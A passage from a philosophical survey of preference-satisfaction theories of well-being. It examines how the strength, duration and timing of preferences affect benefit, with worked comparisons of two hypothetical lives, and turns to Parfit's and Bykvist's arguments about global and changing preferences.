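A defender of the later-time view might let each day's benefit depend on how much the viewer still wants the lead on that day. But then Thursday and Friday would be worth nothing, and so would Gary's two years in Japan, which the view was supposed to count. Forcehimes concludes that anyone who wants benefits to match the strength of preferences should probably look for a different account of when those benefits occur. Lin told Forcehimes that he leaned towards the per-period rule but had reservations, partly because of this problem.

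### Strength as a rate

The per-period rule needs a unit of time. Forcehimes notes that if time is infinitely divisible and every division carries some fixed amount, then any satisfied preference is infinitely good. He assumes that this problem has a solution and counts in days. One solution is to treat strength as a rate, like speed. Twelve units a day is then half a unit an hour, and dividing the day more finely leaves the total unchanged. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, gives a formula of this kind as part of the standard version of the theory:

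benefit = strength of the preference × length of time for which it is satisfied

At a single instant, the duration drops out, which leaves Lukas's sum for a single moment.

Skow also allows satisfaction to come in degrees. A wish for chocolate with a strength of 10, satisfied to degree *r* for one unit of time, is worth 10*r*. Skow makes this change because of a paradox. Suppose someone wants, with a strength of 10, to be badly off, at a moment when their other preferences add up to −6. If this wish is satisfied, their welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, so they are not badly off and the wish is frustrated. If it is frustrated, their welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, so they are badly off and the wish is satisfied. If the wish can be partly satisfied, their welfare can fall between these two totals. Degrees would also be useful in ordinary cases. If Emil had died with only the last few entries of his dictionary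 missing, his wish could count as partly satisfied.

### People who change their minds

In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom gives a separate reason to think that duration matters. Alice and Bob each live for two hours. Alice wants throughout that a certain wall be yellow, while Bob wants it to be blue for the first hour and green for the second. All three wishes are equally strong, and someone will paint the wall a single colour long after both are dead. Bostrom thinks yellow is better, because it gives Alice everything she wanted, whereas blue or green gives Bob only half of what he wanted, and the two people matter equally. If duration were irrelevant, the three colours would be equally good, because each satisfies one preference.

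Bostrom counts the minutes for which each colour is wanted, which gives 120 for yellow, 60 for blue and 60 for green. A second person like Bob would produce a three-way tie. Under the fixed-total rule, blue would be as good for Bob as yellow is for Alice. But Bob could then get twice as much as Alice out of the same two hours if both his wishes came true, merely because he changed his mind and so gained a second preference with its own total. The problem is worse if his taste drifts gradually from blue to green and he tolerates small differences in shade. He then has infinitely many slightly different preferences, and a single shade could satisfy infinitely many of them, which would outweigh a thousand people like Alice.

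Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the weight of a preference is proportional to how long the person holds it, and that only experienced time counts. If unconscious time also counted, someone who wanted to be king could sleep dreamlessly for many thousands of years until their wish outweighed everybody else's.

Late changes of mind are a problem for this principle. Simbad, a sailor, has always wanted a burial at sea, but in the last week of his life he decides he would rather lie beside his wife in the churchyard. Simple proportionality favours the sea, because he wanted that for much longer. Bostrom suggests that Simbad may always have wanted a fitting end to his life and only recently understood what that would be, or that his later wish was better informed. Bostrom accepts that if we rule out every such explanation, someone who aims only at satisfying preferences should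 bury Simbad at sea. Many people will still favour the churchyard, perhaps more out of respect for his decision than concern for his welfare. They may also think that a person's latest wish deserves more weight than simple proportionality gives to a wish held for one week.

### Strength that changes over time

The wishes in Bostrom's example differ only in how long they last, but the strength of real preferences rises and falls. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, examines a form of concurrentism on which the size of a benefit depends on how strong the preference is when it is satisfied. A driver in a rage may want very badly, for a quarter of an hour, to shout at another motorist, while a writer may spend years with a moderate desire to finish a book. On this rule, shouting does the driver more good than finishing the book does the writer. If the writer's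 enthusiasm dips on the last afternoon, finishing the book then is worth much less than it would have been that morning.

Our discomfort about the driver may be partly about consequences. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, distinguishes what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. If a thirsty man drinks from a polluted river, quenching his thirst is good for him in itself, but the illness that follows frustrates many of his other preferences. Shouting at strangers can turn out badly in the same way. But in the writer's case, no bad consequence explains why a dip in mood should make the book worth so much less.

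Another possible defence is that preferences can feel stronger or weaker than they are, which Mariqueo-Russell accepts. People forget that they wanted to pay off a credit card before the fine was due, and most employees strongly want to keep their jobs but feel this only when their jobs are under threat. A smoker who has given up may yield to a craving that feels overwhelming, although their wish to stay off cigarettes is stronger. Perhaps the driver's rage only feels like a strong preference. Mariqueo-Russell thinks this makes the problem less common but doesn't solve it, since the real strength of a preference can change too.

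Bostrom is more sceptical about preferences that people have without being aware of them. If only experienced time counts, a wish gains no weight during dreamless sleep, and it would be odd if the same unnoticed wish began to gain weight once the sleeper dreamed about chess. Bostrom therefore leans towards counting preferences only while people are conscious of them. This would reduce the 25,000 units to those gained on the few occasions when the person thinks about life on other worlds, but it would also mean that the employee's wish to keep a job doesn't count most of the time.

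### Processes and outcomes

The strength of a desire can also change while a person is getting what they want. Someone on a roller coaster may badly want to be there at the start, hardly want it on a steep climb, and want it moderately by the end. In a footnote, Heathwood suggests treating desires as existing only for an instant or a very brief interval. Each of these desires has one strength, and the ride satisfies a long series of them. On Heathwood's theory, the worth of getting something depends on how long a person both wants it and has it, and how strongly they want it during that time, not on how long they waited for it.

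Mariqueo-Russell objects that people ordinarily want things, such as staying in a relationship, for years rather than for a succession of instants. He also argues that Heathwood's suggestion overvalues processes and undervalues outcomes. Suppose an instant lasts one second. Someone who wants to play football, and plays for ninety minutes, has 5,400 satisfied desires. Someone who wants to reach the summit of Everest has one, in the second they get there. For the two to benefit equally, the climber's desire would have to be 5,400 times as strong as each of the footballer's.

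Heathwood could answer that for years afterwards the climber will also want to have reached the summit. Mariqueo-Russell replies that the world might end straight after the climb, and that people who achieve something late in life have little time left for such wishes.

The figure of 5,400 depends on the assumption that a person wants the outcome and has it at the same time for only a second. But many outcomes last, such as a treaty staying in force or a book staying finished, and the people who wanted them may go on wanting them. Their benefits then build up over time, as the footballer's do. Some philosophers hold that a desire ends as soon as the person sees that it is satisfied, and if they are right, the charge holds. It would be even more serious on Heathwood's theory, which counts only the time when a person both wants a thing and has it, because an outcome that never overlapped with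 the wanting would be worth nothing. Mariqueo-Russell's point about late achievements still applies in either case. Emil may go on wanting his dictionary to be in print until he dies, but he has only a month of both wanting it and having it.

### Average strength and time held

Mariqueo-Russell proposes a *stability-adjusted* theory. The benefit of satisfying a preference depends on the preference's average strength over the whole time the person has it, and it increases with the length of that time. The harm of frustrating a preference depends on the same two things. The writer's dip in enthusiasm barely affects the average, and the driver's rage is too short to count for much.

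Multiplying average strength by the number of days is the simplest way to combine strength and time, but it gives the sum of the daily strengths, just as the per-period rule does on the time-of-desire view. The faint lifelong wish would again be worth over 25,000 units. Mariqueo-Russell therefore suggests that each additional period should add less than the one before, and perhaps eventually nothing. He doesn't specify a curve, but taking the square root of the number of days illustrates the effect. The strengths here are invented, apart from the child's.

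| Preference | Average strength | Days held | Strength × days | Strength × √days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shouting at a motorist | 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Finishing a book | 4 | 900 | 3,600 | 120 |
| Not being alone in the universe | 1 | 25,600 | 25,600 | 160 |

With the square root, the book is worth far more than the shouting, but the faint wish about the universe is still worth more than the book. If days after the thousandth added nothing, the faint wish would be worth about 32, less than the book. The ranking therefore depends on a curve that the theory does not specify.

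Mariqueo-Russell denies that the adjustment is arbitrary. He argues that every preference theorist has to say how strength affects benefit, and that using a preference's strength at the moment it is satisfied is no less arbitrary than using its average strength. He adds that people tend to identify more with preferences they have held for a long time. That is a fair reason to give those preferences more weight, but it doesn't tell us how much more.

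If holding a preference for longer makes satisfying it more valuable, people could benefit by making themselves wait. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this in some cases. A wish to climb Everest at some point before dying may begin as a whim and gradually become a serious goal, and it may then be better to satisfy it later. But thirsty people do not benefit from putting off a drink. One reason is that waiting frustrates their wish to be free of discomfort. Another is that some preferences are for immediate satisfaction. A child who wants to open the presents before Christmas has a frustrated preference every day until then, whereas a preference for taking a walk at any time before sunset is frustrated only if the sun sets before the walk happens.

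The child gains nothing overall by waiting only if the harm of each extra day of frustration is at least as great as the value that day adds to the eventual satisfaction. This is plausible if extra days add less and less value, but it is a further assumption. The walk is still a problem for the theory, which implies that, other things being equal, someone who has wanted a walk since noon does better to go at five than at two. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this implication.

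The second objection concerns wishes that grow or fade. Two people hold a wish for the same length of time and with the same average strength, but one person's wish grows to three times its initial strength while the other's shrinks to a third. On the stability-adjusted theory, they benefit equally when their wishes come true, though many people would say the first benefits at least slightly more. Mariqueo-Russell suspects that people say this because of how much better the first person feels, and preference theorists already deny that feelings determine welfare. He also points out that most people want to feel pleased, so the first person probably satisfies an additional preference.

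But we might think that the second person benefits less because they care less about the thing by the time they get it. If their wish had faded completely, they would be in Gary's position. Mariqueo-Russell leaves open whether a person must still have a preference when its object arrives. If they must, Gary gets nothing, while someone with the faintest trace of the same wish gets the benefit of its full average strength. A tiny change at the last moment then makes a large difference, which is the kind of result Mariqueo-Russell introduced the average to prevent. Dropping the requirement removes the jump, but then Gary benefits from living in Japan after all.

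### Counting values instead

Some philosophers who share these concerns would count values instead of preferences. Jason Raibley holds that a person's welfare depends mainly on realising their values, meaning attitudes they stably identify with. People approve of having these attitudes, see them as representing who they want to be, and treat them as reasons for what they do. On this kind of *value-fulfilment theory*, satisfying a passing rage often does the driver no good, and the same is true of satisfying a long-standing craving that the person disowns.

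Mariqueo-Russell objects that babies and many animals cannot value things in this sense, although their lives can clearly go well or badly. A value-fulfilment theorist therefore has to either add another source of welfare, as Raibley does by allowing that certain feelings matter too, or apply the theory only to those who can value things. In the second case, the standard for a child's welfare changes when the child acquires this ability. Preference theorists can use one standard for everyone. Mariqueo-Russell also sees little to gain from switching to value fulfilment, since his own theory already gives fleeting urges very little weight.

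Addictions are the harder case. Like Heathwood, Mariqueo-Russell says satisfying a craving is good for the addict in itself but bad overall, because the addiction damages their health, finances and relationships, which frustrates more preferences and stronger ones. He admits it sounds wrong to say people benefit from satisfying an addiction that does them no harm and gives them no pleasure. But he trusts intuitions about real addicts more than intuitions about extreme imaginary ones, and thinks most people with such an addiction would want to be rid of it. Some compulsions may not be desires. For example, the urge to jump that people sometimes feel at great heights rarely moves anyone to act.

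The stability adjustment weakens this defence. Addictions can last for decades, and the adjustment gives a twenty-year-old craving a larger boost than a two-year-old wish to be free of it. How long someone has wanted something is only a rough guide to whether they identify with wanting it, and in a case like this a value-fulfilment theorist can appeal to the identification directly.

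## Frequent rewards and one late payoff compared

Two simplified lives show how much the rules differ. Life F is a frequent-reward life of forty years. At the start of each year, the person forms a preference of strength 3. They get what they want after nine months and have it for the last three, and then both the preference and its object end. Life L is a late-payoff life of the same length. The person has one preference of strength 30 throughout, and it is satisfied only for the last six months. Nothing else in either life is good or bad for the person.

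On the fixed-total rule, F is worth 40 × 3 = 120 and L is worth 30. On the per-period rule, the totals depend on which periods count. A concurrentist counts only the time when the person both wants the thing and has it, so F is worth 40 × 3 × ¼ = 30 and L is worth 30 × ½ = 15. The later-time view, the time-of-object view and Choo's view give the same figures here, because nothing in these lives lasts longer than the person's desire for it. On the time-of-desire view, every year of wanting counts, so F is worth 120 and L is worth 30 × 40 = 1,200.

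The table also applies the square-root illustration of Mariqueo-Russell's theory, counting the time a person has a preference in years instead of days.

| Rule | Life F | Life L | Strength at which L would match F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | 120 | 30 | 120 |
| Per period, concurrentism | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| Strength × √years | 120 | 190 | 19 |
| Per period, time-of-desire | 120 | 1,200 | 3 |

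The time-of-desire view favours L so heavily because, at every moment of either life, the person wants exactly one thing and will get it. L is therefore better whenever its one preference is stronger than each of the small ones.

Dorsey accepts that longer-held preferences matter more because they affect more times in a person's life, and considers a case where this seems to give the wrong answer. A thirty-year-old wants not to get Alzheimer's disease. In one version of their life they get it at fifty, and in another at seventy-nine. In both, the wish ends when the disease begins, and they die at eighty. The frustrated wish lasts twenty years in the first version and forty-nine in the second, so the view seems to imply that the early illness is better. Dorsey replies that people who want to avoid the disease also want any period of it to be short, and that the illness would frustrate many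 other wishes. Leaving those wishes aside, Dorsey finds it not so implausible that the later illness is worse in one respect, because it frustrates a wish the person had held for much longer.

Long-held preferences also make failure worse. If L's goal is never reached, L is worth −1,200 on the time-of-desire view. Assuming F's rewards are certain, L would need a 55 per cent chance of success at the outset to match F in expectation. On the square-root rule, it would need about 82 per cent.

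### An earlier payoff

For a concurrentist, a small change of date can reverse the ranking. If L's payoff came a year before the end instead of six months, L would be worth 30, the same as F. If it came ten years before the end and the person still wanted it throughout, L would be worth 300. The date makes no difference on the other three rules in the table, because they ignore how long the person has what they wanted.

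On the square-root rule, the comparison depends on whether extra years eventually stop adding value, as Mariqueo-Russell allows. If years after the sixteenth added nothing, L would be worth 30 × 4 = 120 and the lives would tie. If years after the tenth added nothing, L would be worth about 95 and F would be better.

### Whether waiting is frustration

The table treats the time before a payoff as neutral. But Lukas's formula subtracts frustrated preferences, and for most of both lives the person lacks what they want. If a concurrentist counts all of that time as frustration at full strength, the totals become:

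F = 30 − (40 × 3 × ¾) = −60

L = 15 − (30 × 39½) = −1,170

Both lives are now worse than a life with no preferences, and L is much worse than F. L would also be worse the more the person cared about the goal. With the payoff six months before the end, L matches F only if its preference has a strength of about 1.5. If the strength stays at 30, the payoff would have to come nineteen years before the end for L to match F. The time-of-desire view avoids these results because, on that view, a preference counts as satisfied from the start if what the person wants eventually happens.

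L's total stays negative even if frustration counts for much less than satisfaction. If frustration has a fifth of the weight, F rises to 12, but L is still at −222. L breaks even only if a unit of frustration counts for no more than 1/79 of a unit of satisfaction. Whether L's total is negative therefore depends almost entirely on whether waiting is bad at all.

Shelly Kagan doubts that an unsatisfied preference is bad in itself, because someone who lacks what they want misses an improvement, which is not the same as being harmed. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, answers by comparing two cloudy days. On the first, you don't care whether it is sunny, so the cloud is neutral for you, while on the second you want sun. The second day seems worse for you than the first, and since the first is neutral, the second must contain something bad.

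That is a good reply to Kagan, but it doesn't show that L's years of waiting are bad. The wish for sun is about today's weather, and Heathwood deliberately discusses only wishes about the present. Someone in the fifth year of a forty-year project may want to finish it at some point in their life, and nothing that has happened so far is contrary to that wish. As with the wish for a walk before sunset, Mariqueo-Russell would call this *anticipation* rather than frustration. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley had already proposed a state that is neither satisfaction nor frustration. They hold that a preference that depends on a condition is *cancelled* if the condition fails.

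If both people are willing to wait, the totals return to 30 and 15. But small wishes are often for something now, such as a drink or a seat on the train, while large ones are often for something to happen eventually. If F's wishes are all for immediate satisfaction and L's single wish is not, F is worth −60 and L is worth 15, so L is better.

Describing L's wish as a wish to succeed *at some time* raises a difficulty. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* treats a statement with a date in it as true at all times or at none, and the same reasoning seems to apply to "I succeed at some time in my life". If that statement is true, it is true throughout the forty years, so a concurrentist would have to count L's wish as satisfied throughout and give L 1,200 instead of 15. To keep L at 15, a concurrentist can borrow Choo's reply to Bruckner that a person does not have what they want until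 it has come about. The wish would then be unsatisfied for thirty-nine and a half years without being frustrated.

In *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, Pallies (2022) gives a different reason why waiting for a reward might not be bad for us. He divides desires into attraction, such as looking forward to a film, and aversion, such as dreading a trip to the dump. Most desires contain some of each, but not always in equal amounts. For example, Pallies strongly wants not to be covered in ants. It would be very bad for him if he were, but he is hardly better off each day for being free of them. He concludes that getting what attracts us is good and missing it is not bad, while getting what we are averse to is bad and avoiding it is not good.

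On this view, the waiting in L is harmless if the person is only attracted to the goal. But people who badly want to finish something usually also dislike not having finished, and even a little dislike matters over forty years. Pallies suggests that a desire's strength is something like the sum of the attraction and the aversion. If 0.375 units of L's 30-unit desire were aversion to not having succeeded yet, the harm would cancel the whole benefit of the last six months.

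Heathwood tentatively agrees that the bad counterpart of satisfied desire is getting what one is averse to, but points out that Pallies's cases do not rule out a mixed view, on which unmet attraction is slightly bad but less bad than satisfied attraction is good. Because the person in L waits so long, unmet attraction would have to be only very slightly bad. A distant goal does not seem to be frustrated merely because it is distant, but the person may also want to be finished by now, or to be making faster progress, and those desires can be frustrated for years.

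### Diminishing returns

Economists often assume that each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before, so a graph of value against quantity is *concave*, meaning that it rises but gets flatter. A second holiday in the same year, for example, may add less than the first. A concave function favours rewards that are spread out. If the value of a year is the square root of the benefits in that year, counted by the fixed-total rule, then F is worth 40 × √3, or about 69, and L is worth √30, or about 5.5. For L to match F, its single preference would need a strength of 4,800, compared with 120 without the square root.

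A preference theorist probably should not apply such a function to strengths. Diminishing returns are plausible for money and holidays because people usually want the next unit less than the last, but the lower strength of the later preference already reflects this. If L's goal has a strength of 30, the person already wants it ten times as much as a goal of strength 3, so taking the square root counts diminishing returns twice.

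One could still defend the function as a judgement about how to distribute benefits within a life. Perhaps a benefit matters more in a year that contains little else, just as many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Someone who accepts this judgement should say that L is worse because its first thirty-nine years contain nothing good on this way of counting, not because the success was worth less to the person than they thought.

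### Discounting and temporal neutrality

Economists also discount future benefits, dividing a benefit that is *t* years away by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly rate. At 3 per cent, a payoff of 30 after forty years is worth about 9 at the start. F's rewards shrink less, from 120 to about 69, because most of them come sooner. On the fixed-total rule, F's total is therefore more than seven times the late payoff, up from four times without discounting.

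On the square-root rule, discounting can reverse the ranking if the benefit falls in the year of the payoff. L then drops from 190 to 58, below F's 69. On the time-of-desire view, discounting leaves L ten times as good as F, because both lives' benefits are spread evenly over the forty years.

*Temporal neutrality* is the view that the date of a benefit does not in itself affect how much it counts. Henry Sidgwick held that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He made an exception for uncertainty, since we can usually predict the next minute better than the next year. John Rawls agreed in *A Theory of Justice* that it is irrational to care less about a part of one's life merely because it comes later. Parfit argued against discount rates in public policy by comparing time with space. Events far away may be harder to predict or influence, but nobody suggests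 discounting them by a fixed percentage for every yard. If we discount later events because they are uncertain, we should allow for the uncertainty directly.

Risk is the usual practical reason to discount a late payoff, but it doesn't make the payoff less good for someone who gets it. If L's person has a 3 per cent risk each year of dying or having to give up, their chance of lasting forty years is about 30 per cent, and the expected payoff is again about 9. Someone choosing a life at thirty should take that risk seriously, but it no longer matters once we know that the person succeeded. Economists also discount money because it can earn interest in the meantime, but satisfied preferences don't earn interest.

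Discounting by date also makes the value of a life depend on when someone assesses it. Under the square-root rule with a 3 per cent discount, F is worth 69 and L 58 when assessed from the start. If the person looks back from the final year and discounts past rewards at the same rate, F is worth about 71 and L the full 190. L has gone from the worse life to the better one, although nothing in either life has changed. This dependence may be acceptable in a theory of what to care about at a given moment, but not in a theory of how good the life was.

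Parfit also questioned neutrality, since if people can rationally give special weight to themselves over others, it is unclear why they may not give special weight to the present over the future. But his challenge, like Dorsey's example of the organ, concerns what a person has reason to do or care about now. It does not support the idea that L's success was worth only 9 to the person who achieved it.

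Many people prefer to have good things sooner, and a preference theorist may be reluctant to dismiss this impatience. Wanting a reward soon is a preference like any other, so if the reward comes late, that preference is frustrated and we can subtract its strength from the total. This does not require a fixed discount on the person's other preferences, or on the preferences of people who don't mind waiting.

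### What adding up strengths requires

When we add up these totals, we assume that a preference of strength 30 is ten times as strong as one of strength 3. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, examines what must be true of well-being for such sums to make sense. An *ordinal* scale only puts things in order. An *interval* scale, such as Celsius, also lets us compare differences, but its zero is arbitrary. Two objects at 2 °C do not have a combined temperature of 4 °C. To add amounts, we need a *ratio* scale, which has a true zero, like the scales for length and mass.

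Changing the zero point of the strength scale can reverse the comparison between F and L. If we subtract 2.5 from every strength, each of F's preferences has a strength of 0.5 and L's has a strength of 27.5. The difference between these strengths is still 27, but on the fixed-total rule F is now worth 20 and L is worth 27.5, so L is better. If strengths were measurable only on an interval scale, both sets of numbers would be equally correct, and there would be no fact about which life had the higher total.

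For preference theorists, indifference is a natural candidate for zero. In Heathwood's example, a person who does not care about the weather is neither better nor worse off when it is cloudy. But Nebel argues that we also need an operation on the things measured that works like addition. For example, laying two rods end to end produces a rod whose length is the sum of theirs, which is why it makes sense to say that one rod is ten times as long as another.

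The obvious counterpart for lives is to put one stretch of life after another. Nebel finds two of the conditions for this kind of measurement hard to accept. *Independence* requires that replacing one stretch with an equally good one never changes how the whole life compares with others. Nebel's counterexample is a person who works for years to become an astronaut and then succeeds. This life may be better than one with equally good early years that had nothing to do with space. If waiting is neutral and concurrentism is true, the first thirty-nine and a half years of L are worth zero. Independence then implies that L would be just as good if the person had spent those years wanting nothing and formed the preference only six months before the end.

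Under the *Archimedean* condition, enough small goods can outweigh any good, however great. On the fixed-total rule, a life with one satisfied preference of strength 0.001 a year overtakes L after 30,000 years. Many people would still choose L. But rejecting the Archimedean condition while keeping Independence creates a different problem. Suppose a wonderful life is better than any number of barely good stretches, and that we can divide it into equally good parts, each as short as we like. Given some standard assumptions, each part, even if it lasts only a second, must also be better than any number of barely good stretches.

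Nebel's most promising alternative is to combine facts instead of stretches of time. Some facts are good for a person in the most basic way, and for a preference theorist these would be facts such as *she wants to hear the song and she hears it*. If two of these facts are equally good and combining them adds nothing else good or bad for her, having both is twice as good as having one. L's preference would be ten times as strong as one of F's if satisfying it were exactly as good for the person as satisfying ten separate preferences of strength 3.

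This allows the order of events to matter, since *her work led to her success* can be a further basic good with its own value. But it requires that we can always find enough basic goods that do not affect one another's value, and Nebel doubts that we can if the most important goods consist in how the parts of a life fit together. Nebel concludes only that philosophers cannot take for granted that well-being can be added up.

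## Preferences about one's life as a whole

If the strengths of preferences can't safely be added up, we can still ask which whole life a person would rather have. Parfit calls a theory *summative* if it adds up all of a person's preferences. A *global* theory counts only global preferences, which are about the person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Wanting a drink this evening is a *local* preference, while wanting not to spend one's life as an alcoholic is a global one.

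On a global theory, L is better for the person than F if they would prefer L whichever of the two lives they led. This comparison requires no multiplication. L can be better even though F has four times L's total on the fixed-total rule and L's payoff comes six months before the end, because the person could take both facts into account and still prefer L.

The idea is older than Parfit. Henry Sidgwick considered but eventually rejected the proposal that a person's good is what they would now want on the whole if they could accurately foresee and imagine the results of every course open to them. Rawls later identified a person's good with the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection. Heathwood classes both proposals as global theories.

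### A craving every morning

In his main argument against summative theories, Parfit imagines telling someone who accepts such a theory that he is about to improve their life, then injecting them with a drug. Every morning afterwards, they wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but would become very painful if unmet for an hour. This never happens, because Parfit provides an ample supply. The injections give no pleasure and have no unpleasant after-effects, and the person spends the rest of each day as before.

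Most people would prefer not to become addicted, and would keep regretting it if they did. But these preferences may be weak, since the only drawbacks are the thought of being addicted and the bother of carrying supplies. Suppose the craving has a strength of 10, and the wish to be free of it has a strength of 2 and is counted again each day. Each day then adds 10 − 2 = 8 to the person's total, or more than 100,000 over forty years. A summative theory therefore implies that Parfit has greatly benefited them by making them addicted.

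A global theory leaves out the cravings, because the person already considered them when forming a preference about the addiction as a whole. Only the preference not to be addicted remains, so the drug makes their life worse. Parfit also considers the simpler remedy of ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have. He rejects it because someone in agony strongly wants the agony to stop, and would prefer not to have that desire either. If unwanted desires didn't count, great pain could not be bad for anyone.

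Heathwood doubts that Parfit's drug case is possible. The addict strongly wants the injection, knows when it is happening and still wants it then, yet is supposed to get no pleasure from it. Parfit holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, so by his own account the injections should be pleasant. In that case the addiction is hard to distinguish from a fondness for morning coffee in someone who never runs out of it, and Heathwood can't see what is bad about it. He suspects that the word *addiction* distorts our judgement, because psychologists define addiction partly by the distress or harm it causes, and Parfit's drug causes none.

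If the drug gives no pleasure, the craving looks like a mere disposition to reach for the syringe, and Heathwood's version of the theory already excludes wants that hold no real appeal for the person. A summative theorist can therefore answer Parfit's case whether or not the injections are pleasant, so the case gives less support to global theories than Parfit thought.

*Global Preferences* (2005), a blog post that sides with Parfit, gives both kinds of preference a role. Once someone is addicted, having the drug is best for them because it satisfies their current desires. But when we compare a life with the addiction to a life without it, we should go by which life the person prefers. This explains why it can be right to give an addict the drug but wrong to make someone an addict.

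### Fifty great years or an endless drab life

In his other argument, Parfit imagines a choice between two lives. One consists of fifty years of great happiness, achievement and love. The other goes on indefinitely, with a few small pleasures each day and nothing bad. Since every day adds a little, the longer life eventually has the higher total. Parfit does not believe it would be the better life, and expects that he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he led.

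Heathwood points out that summative theories count global preferences too. If Parfit spends the drab life wishing he had the other one, the frustration of that wish could outweigh the day's small pleasures and make the total negative. To keep the drab life's total high, we have to suppose that he has no view of his life as a whole. A global theory can then use only the preferences he has in the fifty-year life.

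Heathwood also makes a step-by-step argument about whole lives, like the one Forcehimes made about faint wishes. If each life in a series lasts twice as long as the one before and is 95 per cent as good at every moment, then after about ninety steps a life lasts roughly 6 × 10^28 years and is a hundredth as good at every moment as the first. Heathwood thinks Parfit would prefer each life to the one before it, so consistency requires him to prefer the last life to the first. If he doesn't, a global theory that takes his preferences as they are will contradict itself, and one that first makes them consistent will probably favour the drab last life.

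Parfit could refuse one of the steps. He might want his life to have a certain level of love and achievement, and decline to go below it for any number of extra years. Heathwood would find this odd, because the lives on either side of the refused step are so similar in quality. But a global theorist can't object if that is what Parfit really prefers. J. M. E. McTaggart accepted the long drab life decades before Parfit rejected it. He thought people resist it because they can't properly imagine such long periods.

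### Missing, mistaken and overbearing preferences

Babies and most animals have no preferences about their lives as a whole, and some adults never form any. Taken strictly, a global theory implies that nothing is good or bad for them. Heathwood mentions a possible fix, which is to consider which whole life they would want if they did form global preferences. An unreflective adult has tastes and attachments that might lead to such a preference, so the question may have an answer. For a newborn or a dog, it is hard to see what could determine the answer except the local preferences that the theory was meant to exclude.

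People also form global preferences in ignorance. Emil at thirty may have wanted to give his life to the dictionary without knowing how lonely the work would be. Parfit would consult the preferences Emil would have if he knew the relevant facts about each life. James Griffin objects that the learning that would make someone want a thing may also be necessary for enjoying it. A person who has never acquired the taste for caviar gains nothing from eating it, even if he would want it once he fully appreciated it. Similarly, a fully informed Emil might prefer a life that would not benefit the real Emil.

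Peter Railton's solution is to ask what the informed Emil would want *for the uninformed Emil*. Heathwood replies that the informed Emil might despise his ignorant self and wish him ill. We could require the informed Emil to want what is good for his ignorant self, but then we would be using the notion that the theory is supposed to explain.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer question why even a well-informed global preference should always prevail over local ones. Heathwood imagines someone whose severe religious upbringing has left them with a preference against certain innocent pleasures, which they nevertheless enjoy regularly. It would be best for them to lose the aversion. If they can't, Heathwood thinks they do better to enjoy the pleasures and leave the global preference frustrated, provided it is the weaker of the two preferences. A global theorist has to say that the pleasures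 are worth nothing to them, which is hard to believe. The theorist could avoid this by counting both preferences according to their strength, but summative theorists already do that.

### Preferences that change with time

Global preferences can also change. Heathwood notes that Richard Brandt thought changing desires were the fundamental difficulty for the whole preference theory. R. M. Hare's rule, which is close to concurrentism, counts only what people want at each time for that same time. But a preference about one's whole life is mostly about other times, so the rule would discard most of what a global theory counts.

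Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, instead takes into account the person's preferences at every time. He imagines a writer whose one aim in life has been to produce a masterpiece and win posthumous fame. The writer finishes the book, falls fatally ill, and on his last day calmly decides that he cares nothing for fame and would rather not publish. If asked in his youth whether to leave the decision to this changed later self, he would probably have said no. His earlier preference was therefore not conditional on his keeping it, and Bricker thinks it still counts.

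To combine the preferences, Bricker scores each possible life at every moment by how highly the person ranks it then, and averages the scores over the whole life. The dying writer's change of heart affects the average only slightly. Bricker uses an average instead of a sum because of cases like this one. A man with incurable cancer can die at fifty or live to fifty-one, with a last year of decline that he has always considered worthless. Every year, he rates the longer life at 100 and the shorter at 101. If the yearly scores are added, the longer life gets the higher total (51 × 100 = 5,100, against 50 × 101 = 5,050), even though he ranks it lower at every moment. If they are averaged, the shorter life scores higher, at 101 against 100.

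Bricker's subject is prudence, or what a person would do to make the most of their life. He allows that on another conception of prudence, past preferences don't matter and the writer should leave the book unpublished. This is the familiar disagreement over whether abandoned ideals count, and the average doesn't resolve it, because we can use the average to weigh the young man's preference only if we already agree that the preference counts.

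### Preferences that depend on which life one leads

Averaging over time does not help when each possible life would produce different preferences. Parfit imagines choosing between an evening reading *King Lear* and an evening at a party, knowing he will be glad of whichever he chooses. If only his actual preferences counted, whichever evening he chose would be the better one. He therefore also considers how glad he would have been had he chosen the other. If reading would leave him very glad and the party only mildly glad, reading gives him the better evening.

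Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) discusses a harder example, in which you will prefer to be single if you marry and prefer to be married if you stay single. His *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) shows that trouble can arise even when a person would have the same preference in both lives. The numbers below are his, applied to F and L. A positive number means the person favours a life, a negative number means they dislike it, and 0 means they are indifferent.

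| | Attitude to L | Attitude to F |
|---|---|---|
| While leading L | 0 | −2 |
| While leading F | 8 | 6 |

This person prefers L to F whichever life they lead, so L is better on the simple global theory. But they would like F while leading it and be indifferent to L while leading it. It seems natural to say that a life is good for a person if they favour it while leading it. F would then be good and L neutral, so L would not be better than F, which contradicts the simple global theory.

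Bykvist compares how much the person favours L while leading L with how much they favour F while leading F. He gives up the idea that preferences between the two lives determine which is better. The person's attitude is 6 to F and 0 to L, so F is better. The envy the person in F feels for L doesn't count, because it concerns a life they are not leading. If envy or regret spoils F for them, this will already have lowered their attitude to F as a whole.

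He also shows that unanimous preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose there are three lives, and the person would rank them as follows:

- while leading life 1: 3, then 1, then 2
- while leading life 2: 1, then 2, then 3
- while leading life 3: 2, then 3, then 1

The person prefers life 1 to life 2 in both of those lives, life 2 to life 3 in both of those, and life 3 to life 1 in both of those. If one life were better than another whenever the person preferred it in both, life 1 would be better than life 2, life 2 better than life 3, and life 3 better than life 1.

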